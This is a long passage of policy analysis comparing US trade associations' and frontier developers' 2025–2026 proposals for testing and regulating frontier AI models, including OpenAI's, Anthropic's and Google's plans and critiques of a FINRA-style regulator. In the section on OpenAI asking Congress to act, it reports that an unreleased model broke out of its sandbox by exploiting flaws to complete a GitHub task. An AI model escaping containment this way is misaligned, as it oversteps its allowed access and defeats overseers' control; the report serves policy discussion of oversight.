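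SIIA endorsed the Senate bill when it cleared committee in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. When Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced the bill in February 2026, SIIA (2026) backed it again and complained that NIST lacked resources. In a statement on CAISI's frontier-model evaluations, BSA called CAISI "the right institutional home" for the work and said it should bring companies together "on a voluntary basis".

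After President Trump signed the June 2026 order, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances* urged Congress to "make these protections mandatory". ARI had been ITI's partner in the 2024 letters, which did not ask for mandatory requirements.

### One rule instead of fifty

In October 2025 several associations sent the White House science office their views on which rules were holding AI back. TechNet (2025) argued that existing laws, including those on competition and civil rights, can handle most AI risks. It wanted new AI mandates only for "demonstrable gaps" that agencies could not close by clarifying a law, issuing guidance on enforcement or coordinating with each other. It added that overlapping rules would be especially hard on small and mid-sized developers.

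This is a sensible standard for a new law, but a testing mandate might meet it. Existing law forbids people to make biological weapons but does not require a developer to find out whether a model would help someone make them. An agency can't create that duty by clarifying existing law. TechNet could still reply that nobody has demonstrated a gap, since developers already run such tests voluntarily.

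The associations agreed most closely on state laws. NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, told the science office that a "50-state patchwork" creates "impossible compliance burdens" and helps America's rivals. ITI also asked for a coordinated federal framework, according to *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (Smith, 2025).

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. TechNet welcomed it and said states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) that the state laws could deprive small businesses of useful tools, and he asked Congress for a federal framework to make the policy permanent. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the next president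 could withdraw it.

The figure of 1,000 bills counts proposals on AI of every kind, many of which will never pass, so it provides little information about frontier testing. A retailer with stores in 50 states has good reason to worry about 50 different laws on hiring software, but much less reason to worry about California's SB 53, which puts duties on a few large developers.

The frontier laws of the two biggest states to act were also becoming more alike. BSA (2026) pointed out in January that New York was about to amend its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. The argument against a patchwork of state laws becomes stronger if more states require outside reviews, as Illinois has done, because ten states with different test criteria could make a developer commission ten reports on one model.

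Overriding state laws while keeping federal testing voluntary could leave frontier developers with no binding safety duties. The associations differed over whether Congress should replace the state laws with binding federal requirements.

### How much the law should require

BSA gave the most specific answer in its January post, suggesting that Congress create "clear, mandatory obligations" for developers of frontier models that pose certain risks. These developers would have to write a safety framework and disclose relevant information about it. In return, Congress would override state laws on that subject, leaving other AI issues for separate decisions. BSA argued that the federal government is often better placed than a state to deal with national security risks such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

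This proposal would impose the mildest of the five degrees of obligation. But it would extend nationwide a duty that then existed only in state law, so BSA was asking Congress to do more than preempt state laws.

TechNet took a similar position in April 2026. Three House members had just introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers of the largest models must disclose about how those models are trained. TechNet's Liz O'Bagy said its members supported federal transparency regulations that build public trust and speed up innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

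O'Bagy's statement supported transparency rules in general rather than a particular bill. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned that companies might welcome a federal standard but not trust the commission to write it, because critics say the agency has become political. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, thought the bill would mainly create new ways to sue AI companies.

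NetChoice was much more hostile to mandates. In its statement on the June 2026 order, it said it had celebrated when Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Although Biden's order required frontier developers only to file reports, not to get permission, NetChoice said it would have slowed innovation to "the speed of the federal bureaucracy".

Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards after the November 2026 elections (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). It also hoped that the new Democratic majority would pay more attention to consumer protection. Standards could mean anything from voluntary guidance to a compulsory test, so the request alone does not show whether the group supports mandatory testing.

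### Who should have to test

BSA also wanted a company's legal duties to match what it controls. In a July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) recommended "risk-based, role-based" regulation, with narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security.

If a payroll company built an assistant on Anthropic's model and sold it to a restaurant chain, a role-based law might require Anthropic to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack. The payroll company would check that the assistant calculates wages correctly, and the restaurant chain would be responsible for how its managers use the answers. This division is efficient because Anthropic can examine the model without its safeguards, which the restaurant chain can't do.

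The division also suits BSA's members, many of which build products on other companies' models and would rather not pay for a biological weapons test each time. The division is harder to apply if the payroll company trains the model further or connects it to powerful tools, because the company may then create abilities that Anthropic never tested. ARI similarly warned in its May letter to Trump that the software around a model can make the whole system more dangerous. A role-based law would therefore need to define how much a customer can change a model before taking on a developer's duties.

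### Reactions to the June order

The day before Trump signed the order on testing, BSA published *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, which proposed a voluntary, phased release for models that are much better than others at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trusted defenders would get such a model first and use it to repair important systems. BSA wanted one process with defined roles and criteria because it thought deciding informally on each model would not work as more of them appeared.

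When the order came out, BSA (2026) praised it for starting a "structured and transparent process". But by the standard in BSA's own plan, the result was not very structured or transparent, because criteria for trusted partners were missing and the White House later did not publish the framework.

BSA represents cybersecurity companies as well as AI developers, so some of its members could profit from early access. That does not make early access a bad policy, because hospitals and power companies need the repairs.

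TechNet applauded what it called a collaborative approach to cybersecurity. CCIA (2026) particularly liked the voluntary framework for evaluating models and the protections for companies' confidential information and intellectual property. A developer that submits an unreleased model has to trust the government with some of its most valuable secrets, so these protections may matter to CCIA's members almost as much as the voluntary framework.

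NetChoice, the association most opposed to mandates, expected Trump to use the order lightly but feared that a later president would pressure companies and that the framework "will not remain voluntary". It wanted further safeguards against abuse, or a national framework passed by Congress to limit what officials could demand.

NetChoice was right about the danger but probably worried about the wrong president. Trump's own officials restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a release that same month. They used older export powers against Anthropic, so safeguards in the June order alone would not have prevented that restriction.

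Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives from many industries, also welcomed the order, emphasizing the protection of banking, communications and power systems. Its members would be among the victims of an AI-assisted attack, but as customers they also want new models quickly. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a government review of up to 30 days could delay access for companies that rely on frontier models but don't build them.

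### How membership shapes a position

TechNet's executive council includes executives from Google, Amazon, the tax software company Intuit, the stock exchange operator Nasdaq and the online marketplace Etsy, as well as a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins (TechNet, 2026). An association with such a membership will find it hard to campaign for anything that one of its large members strongly opposes.

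Nearly all of TechNet's members would have some reason to dislike pre-approval. Google could have to wait for permission to release a model, Etsy could have to wait to use it, and a venture investor could worry about the next startup to reach the frontier. A voluntary institute places little burden on members and may produce tests they can use. Transparency rules for the largest developers place no burden on Etsy, and Google already publishes information about its models' safety. A single national rule helps every company that operates in several states. TechNet's positions are close to what one would predict from its membership, although a prediction made after seeing the positions is not strong evidence that members' interests explain them.

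Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sits on TechNet's council. He was open to licensing in 2023, and TechNet has been more cautious than that. But Google had turned to voluntary evaluations by March 2025, so TechNet was not holding back a member that wanted stricter rules when it made its filing that October.

OpenAI is a clearer example of a company going further than the trade associations when it speaks for itself. It had signed the October 2024 letter alongside ITI, BSA, SIIA and TechNet. On June 2, 2026, the day BSA and TechNet praised the voluntary order, OpenAI proposed putting the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law before overriding state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The Illinois law requires outside review, so the proposal went further than the safety framework and disclosures that BSA had accepted in January.

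The comparison is loose, because signing a letter together is not the same as belonging to an association. It still fits the idea that associations settle on what all their members can accept, since OpenAI could offer to accept an audit without consulting a retailer or a rival. OpenAI also had something to gain from the offer. Congress had already refused once to override state laws without replacing them, and a company that wanted preemption may have concluded that it would have to accept some federal duties in return. The associations were slower to make that trade. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that in November 2026 CCIA was still leading the industry's case for a single rulebook after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut.

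## June to September 2026: leading developers propose mandatory testing

In June 2026, OpenAI (June 2), Anthropic (June 10) and Google (June 25) published plans that could lead to compulsory outside testing of frontier models. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a stricter version of Google's plan. In early 2025, OpenAI and Google had asked only for voluntary tests, and Anthropic had supported compulsory ones only if the evidence of danger grew stronger. The 2026 plans differ most on whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

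### OpenAI: a required test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Developers would publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI would get a permanent legal basis, more money and faster hiring. Once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. OpenAI did not propose a date for this requirement or a staffing level that would trigger it.

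CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished product is. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

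Some of the plan applies outside the release process. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the leading developers, including the models they use internally. The assessors would also measure progress toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation.

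OpenAI wanted civilian scientists in charge, but the White House order issued the same day gave the main role to the National Security Agency (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). The choice affects how much the public learns, because an intelligence agency would find it harder to let developers publish its findings.

OpenAI's blueprint doesn't contradict Altman's 2025 Senate testimony, in which he called prior approval disastrous, because it wouldn't require developers to get approval. But OpenAI did change its position on whether testing should be voluntary.

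### Anthropic: outside evaluators and four violations

The Anthropic (2026) framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that trained a model with 10^26 operations would be exempt if it earned $100 million and spent $400 million on research. Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested the same revenue threshold to President Trump in May. Its president, Brad Carson, is among the people Dario Amodei thanked for comments on the essay he published with the framework.

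Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, which would also cover any substantially riskier models they used only internally. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

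Anthropic suggested that a government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the model's safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine or bar the developer from releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offered legislators optional limits on these powers. They could require the agency to sue for each remedy, while allowing temporary restrictions when a catastrophe was imminent. They could also let the agency act only on the four violations, and not on its own view of the risk.

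Amodei was firmer in his essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, than Anthropic was in the framework. He compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his plan as a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. But the framework lists that power under "possible approaches" and suggests that legislators could begin with something lighter. The difference became important when Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress.

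The framework also doesn't clearly require the outside evaluation to come before a release. A developer would publish test results when it released a markedly more capable model, but the evaluator would review the latest risk report, which could be several months old. In aviation, by contrast, an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of plane until that type is certified. Legislators who wanted a similar system for AI would have to add a requirement that the evaluation come before the release.

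### Google: a self-regulator for AI developers

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FARO's board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Google argued that such a body could pay market salaries and adapt its standards faster than a government agency.

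At first, the FARO would mainly check procedures. Each frontier developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. The auditor's report would go to the FARO in confidence after the company had a chance to correct problems. Tests of the models could become compulsory once the FARO had adopted technical standards. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary", a detail that summaries of the plan as mandatory testing can obscure.

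Hassabis went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that developers voluntarily share models with the new body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models, but models below the frontier would be exempt. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

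Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the proposed watchdog running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He did not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Unless someone is named to make that decision, or a date is set for it, the voluntary phase could last indefinitely.

### The plans side by side

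| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release, plus periodic checks by certified private assessors | The developer and an independent evaluator, with a government evaluator as a later option | Auditors check procedures in Google's paper; the standards body tests models in Hassabis's essay |
| Who pays | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire their own annual auditors | Undecided, with government money or a pooled fund as options | Mostly industry |
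| Who can stop a release | Nobody | An agency or a court, if Congress chooses that option | Nobody at first; later the standards body |
| What happens on delay | The developer may release after the deadline | No deadline, but giving the evaluator too little time is a violation | No stated rule; once a pass is compulsory, the model would presumably wait |
| What happens to state laws | Congress overrides those on the same risks once a federal framework exists | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals | Washington should lead on national security, with no explicit preemption clause |
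| Nearest degree of obligation | 3 | 3 or 4, depending on the options chosen | 1 or 2 at first, then 5 |

Google's plan could therefore start as the mildest of the three and become the strictest. Requiring every frontier model to pass a test before release is pre-approval, even if a private body grants it.

The companies' plans would also cover different developers. Google suggested a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, but with no revenue or spending condition. The startup in the example above would be exempt from Anthropic's proposed rules but would have to join Google's proposed regulator if its model slightly exceeded Google's threshold. OpenAI did not define its threshold. None of the plans would restrict export controls, so even a model that passed every test could face an order like the one Anthropic received on June 12.

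### One model under each plan

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual AI revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it on September 1. Testers get past its filters in an afternoon, and the model then helps biology graduates complete a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. The testers judge the risk significant, but the developer thinks its monitoring would catch any misuse and still wants to release the model.

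Under OpenAI's plan, with CAISI's mandate in force, CAISI recommends stronger filters. The developer publishes the finding alongside its rebuttal and releases the model on September 1. Some customers may stay away, and the company could be liable if somebody uses the model in an attack. The federal purchasing rule might not help, because it excludes unevaluated models, and CAISI has evaluated this one. If CAISI had missed its deadline, the public might not have learned of the problem before the release.

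Under Anthropic's plan, the outside evaluator publishes the finding, and the agency can act because the risk remains significant even after accounting for the safeguards. If Congress had chosen court enforcement, the agency would have to sue, and could ask for a temporary restriction if the danger was imminent. But the framework describes the violation in terms of models "as deployed", so a bill would need clearer wording to stop this model before September 1.

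If Congress adopted the limit on the agency's discretion and the evaluator called the risk moderate, the agency could not act even if its own biologists disagreed. The limit would protect developers from a hostile administration, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

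Under Google's white paper, the company could release the model if its own safety framework accepts monitoring as an adequate safeguard. It could truthfully attest that it followed its rules, and the annual auditor would later confirm this. Under the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body would find the problem in August but could not prevent the release. Under the compulsory stage, the model would fail and the company would have to fix it before selling it to Americans, though it could still use the model internally or offer it abroad.

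A developer that agreed with testers that its model was unsafe would probably delay it under any of these plans. The plans produce different results mainly when a developer thinks its model is safe and the testers don't, which is also when a developer is most likely to make a serious mistake.

### An international forum

Altman added an international proposal after G7 leaders met company executives in France in June. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes his call in the Financial Times for "a US-led international forum" that would set standards and analyze models' capabilities and risks. The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios compared the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

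Altman's incentive for governments to join the forum is access to American AI. A government has less reason to accept American rules if it can get a nearly equivalent model elsewhere. A week after Lehane's post, *A FINRA for AI?*, a Fortune newsletter (Kahn, 2026), described Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The forum would also need American standards to offer, and Lehane acknowledged that federal legislation would have to provide the foundation.

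### OpenAI asks Congress to act

On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company expected to support bills that "materially raise" safety requirements, even if they differed from its own design. He described the June blueprint as the basis for a law and did not ask for a government veto.

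The post also describes a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for Astra, OpenAI's new model. Before more of its own staff could use Astra, OpenAI required an evaluation of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Lehane did not ask Congress to mandate such a gate.

He did ask that developers be required to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and show that effective safeguards are in place. He also asked that they be required to promptly notify any other organization whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing. Both duties would apply before a model reaches the public, which would help with a weakness of any test done just before release.

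An incident OpenAI disclosed in July shows the weakness of testing models only shortly before public release. According to Kahn, an unreleased model was working in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. It had been told to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it spent an hour finding flaws in the sandbox and used them to get out. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and built new safeguards. A CAISI evaluation shortly before release could have come months too late to prevent the escape. A legal requirement modelled on OpenAI's internal gate would address the problem better, but testers would need access to models much earlier.

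OpenAI also became more willing to accept state rules. In his July post, Lehane warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September he endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which would let the state designate independent organizations to assess AI risks. He still preferred that Washington do this, but wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

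### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's plan, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. This was Microsoft's third position since 2023, when it supported government licensing. The endorsements do not show whether Microsoft wanted the voluntary stage, the compulsory stage or both.

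Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called the plan "thoughtful" and a good starting point for discussion. His comment falls short of an endorsement and is not a detailed company policy. xAI's May agreement with CAISI is better evidence that it accepts voluntary testing. Neither commits the company to supporting a legal requirement.

Meta's position is the hardest to establish. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that every major American frontier developer now took part in CAISI's reviews, but the five companies it named did not include Meta. Kahn also does not name Meta among the supporters of Hassabis's plan. Meta later joined the companies that promised the White House they would hire an outside auditor. A company can make that promise and still oppose compulsory tests, especially if it wants to keep releasing open-weight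 models.

The idea also had support in the administration. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator under the SEC, which the White House was reviewing in July. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser who had reportedly helped delay the June order, thought a self-regulator was better than direct government regulation. The plan probably appealed to both OpenAI and Sacks partly because it left details open.

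### Why the companies say they changed

Amodei wrote that the risks were now clear enough to regulate. In 2025, Anthropic had considered them too unclear for anything beyond transparency rules. Amodei cited Mythos Preview as proof that a model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and he thought biological risks might soon follow.

He also drew on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. If a company writes a rigid list of requirements for future models, he argued, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the work, while major risks may be missing from the list. A company can revise its policy within weeks, but amending a federal law can take years. This is a good argument for a law with flexible standards, but the essay does not mention that Amodei had asked the Senate for compulsory tests in 2023.

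OpenAI also pointed to faster progress. Lehane cited Astra's abilities and evidence that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Altman had warned in 2025 that rules would drive people to foreign products. Lehane argued nearly the opposite, that a technical lead would matter little if people and governments did not trust American AI enough to use it. Both could be true, since American companies would lose customers after either a long delay or a serious accident.

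Google's white paper cites advances in cybersecurity and biology as reasons for new safeguards. Hassabis put more emphasis on the race between companies and countries, which he thought was moving faster than anyone's understanding of the technology. That race gives developers the same reason they had in 2023 to prefer a common rule over slowing down alone.

Self-interest may have contributed too. The companies disliked the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and a fixed procedure would be easier to plan around. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their plans before the June 12 directive, so the restrictions can't explain those plans, but they may help explain why so many executives welcomed Hassabis's proposal a month later. In July Lehane complained that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework, and he asked for a "consistent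 and repeatable approach".

Under its plan, OpenAI would get relief from state rules on frontier safety in return for accepting a federal test that could not stop its products. Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a law at least as strong, and even then to preserve people's right to sue under state law. Escaping state regulation is therefore a more plausible motive for OpenAI's plan than for Anthropic's.

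### A test that depends on CAISI's workload

The most detailed critique of OpenAI's blueprint comes from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan argued that the testing requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. A developer may release its model if CAISI has too few people to finish on time, so the requirement weakens as CAISI's workload grows.

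Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, or 30 models a year in total. If each review takes a team 30 days and CAISI has two teams, it can finish about 24 reviews a year. At least six models a year, or 20%, would reach the market without a finished evaluation. A developer that expected a bad result could improve its chances of avoiding a finished evaluation by submitting its model when CAISI was already overloaded.

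OpenAI can reply that the mandate would begin only when CAISI was ready, and that a deadline stops a slow agency from keeping a harmless product off the market. Khan agreed that avoiding a "single government censor" was a legitimate aim. But CAISI may not stay ready after the law takes effect. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and Congress can cut its budget.

Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release, which would help with a temporary rush but not a lasting staff shortage. In the example, 2.5 models arrive each month and CAISI finishes two, so the backlog grows by one model every two months. A 30-day extension gives the two teams time for two more reviews, which the backlog would use up after about four months. Congress could instead let CAISI hold a model only if early tests had found a specific danger. The agency would then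 have to choose which models to examine first, but it would not have to delay harmless ones.

Her other main concern was that preemption could end developers' state duties before the federal ones were in operation. Congress could override state laws in one sentence, while CAISI might need years to develop tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that preemption should follow once the "comprehensive federal framework" was in place, but did not define when that would be. A law could solve this by keeping the state rules in force until CAISI's compulsory evaluations begin.

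Khan also questioned the need for a new industry of private assessors. Governments usually certify private inspectors when there are too many products for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner, and no developer would pay them. This objection also applies to Anthropic's and Google's plans, though Anthropic wanted the government to build up its own evaluators, who might eventually replace private ones. The best counterargument is that civil service salaries are far below what leading developers offer.

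### A regulator that the industry pays for

A body funded by AI companies might hesitate to offend them. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at NIST, so both had experience of the kind of testing the new body would do.

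The comparison fits private auditors better than it fits the regulator. A bond issuer could switch rating agencies, just as an AI developer could switch auditors under OpenAI's or Google's plan. But the developer couldn't replace a single regulator that every frontier developer had to join. The companies could still influence that regulator through its board, its budget and the experts it hired from them.

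FINRA's record is not very reassuring. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, considered its fines so low that some large firms would rather pay them occasionally than spend enough to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that handle securities disputes, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

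In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Thomas (2026) argued that good design could limit the industry's control of a FINRA-style regulator. He had proposed such a regulator in April, before the companies did. He wanted independent members to hold a majority on its board, and member companies to elect the industry's representatives together so that no company owned a seat. A government agency would approve the regulator's rules and could write its own if the regulator failed to act.

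A small independent majority is weak protection by itself. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so a united industry group needs to persuade only two others to win a vote. Under Thomas's plan, new independent members would also need the support of most industry governors. He argued that this would produce members the companies respected, but it would also let six of the ten industry governors reject a candidate for being too strict.

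His funding proposal is stronger. Companies that provide computing power would pay a levy, within limits set by Congress, and pass the cost on to their customers. No developer could threaten to withhold its contribution, and companies running foreign models on American computers would also contribute. But Google and Microsoft are among the largest providers of computing power, so some of the money would still come from companies whose models would be tested.

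Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral sources could fund the people who define what "safe" means. Research institutions and nonprofits would run the evaluations. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than a board seat does, because whoever sets the pass mark largely determines the result. Nguyen and colleagues did not say where the neutral money would come from, beyond ruling out the industry. Congress would be the obvious source, but Hassabis had turned to industry because the body would need substantial funds.

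Money would not guarantee access either. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that companies decide what evaluators may see for each release. They proposed multiyear agreements that would commit a developer to provide both money and access to its models, including those it used only internally. A company unhappy with a result could not then quietly withdraw its money or its models.

Thomas found little about enforcement in the industry's plans, which did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a failed test. In his version, the developer could appeal to the regulator's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. According to Kahn, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory.

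Thomas also defended using a private body. He estimated that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and he doubted that Congress would ever pay civil servants that much. A private regulator could pay that much, and its board members would be harder for a president to fire than the head of an agency. That independence would also make it harder for voters to influence the regulator if it became too friendly with the companies.

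Critics also objected to the plans' focus on catastrophic risks. Khan noted that OpenAI's definition of frontier safety leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. She found this defensible, because the worst dangers lie elsewhere, but also convenient for a company that sells products to the public. Google would handle such harms separately, mostly through existing law, a division Gondwe (2026) criticized in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Nguyen and colleagues doubted that people would trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear. They proposed protected funding for work on privacy and other rights, and suggested that RAND, a research institution with long experience of classified work, share the evaluations with groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

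## June to September 2026: investors and open-model companies object

Andreessen Horowitz had rejected the idea of a self-regulator for AI before Google proposed one. In the firm's podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, apparently recorded in the spring of 2026, McCune imagined the ten biggest developers writing benchmarks for a regulator to approve. He predicted that they would shape the rules so that "no one else is going to be able to compete".

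### When a benchmark becomes a license

Perault used the word "licensing" more broadly in the podcast than most legislators do. He applied it to a rule that would bar developers from releasing models that score too low on a CAISI or NIST benchmark: "We hear that as licensing." He trusted CAISI to produce a workable benchmark at first, but feared that a small group of companies would gradually reshape it so that they could pass more easily than anyone else.

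Perault had a similar objection to voluntary certification that protects a developer from lawsuits. He argued that a startup that couldn't afford to get certified would face more legal risk than its larger rivals, so certification would hardly be voluntary. He admitted that licensing was "probably not exactly the right term" for this.

By his main definition, Hassabis's plan ends in licensing but OpenAI's does not. Anthropic's framework falls between the two because it sets no required score but might let an agency block a model that an evaluator found too risky.

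The firm was open to some testing. McCune called a permanent legal basis for CAISI "relatively non-controversial". Perault thought a system might work if CAISI offered many affordable benchmarks and developers of every size tested their models against them. Customers would compare the results, agencies could use them when buying AI, and NIST could report on which benchmarks were better.

A choice of benchmarks helps a customer who wants an accurate model. It does much less to prevent catastrophic misuse, because most of the victims are not customers, and an attacker might prefer the model with the worst score. It also lets developers choose whichever test their model passes. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). Requiring developers to publish every result would prevent this without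 setting a pass mark.

### What AI Model Facts would reveal

For disclosure, the firm prefers the short label from its 2025 roadmap, which lists basic facts such as a model's release date and languages. Perault's *AI Model Facts* describes a version that would also give the location of the company's headquarters, links to any content standards or privacy policy, and possibly the model's scores on well-established benchmarks. The developer would correct the label when it learned that an important fact had changed. A startup that fine-tuned someone else's model would not have to produce the same label, because it might not know how the original developer trained the model.

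Perault's first argument for keeping the label short is the firm's usual one about fixed costs, which he thinks penalties for inaccurate disclosures make worse. His second argument is constitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and courts are most willing to accept required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome. He cites a federal appeals court's rulings against two California laws, one requiring companies to assess the risks their services posed to children and the other requiring social media companies to report on how they moderated content. He thinks making a developer predict safety risks would likewise force it to express an opinion.

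The constitutional argument is stronger against requiring developers to forecast risks than against requiring them to report test results. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe means giving an opinion, whereas the number of successful attacks in 100 attempts is a fact. The argument is even weaker against a test run by CAISI, because the government would draw its own conclusions. A power to block a model's release would raise a separate free-speech question.

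The label would cost very little, but it would not show whether a model is dangerous. A label for Mythos could list the model's languages and release date but omit its ability to find software vulnerabilities, unless a hacking benchmark became established enough to include.

### The open-weights letter

In July the debate turned to open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building it by "distilling" Anthropic's Fable 5, that is, training it on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot denied this, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions for such copying, and the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models.

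The industry responded with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Microsoft also helped organize it. Fortune (2026) described a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" the letter.

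The 25 original signatories included Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Mozilla, which had all opposed SB 1047, as well as Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They accepted targeted rules against unlawful copying through distillation but opposed broad limits on the technique.

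The signatories supported "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" but did not say who should do it or what should happen after a bad result. They did not mention mandatory testing or licensing, so a company could sign and still want the government to test the most capable models.

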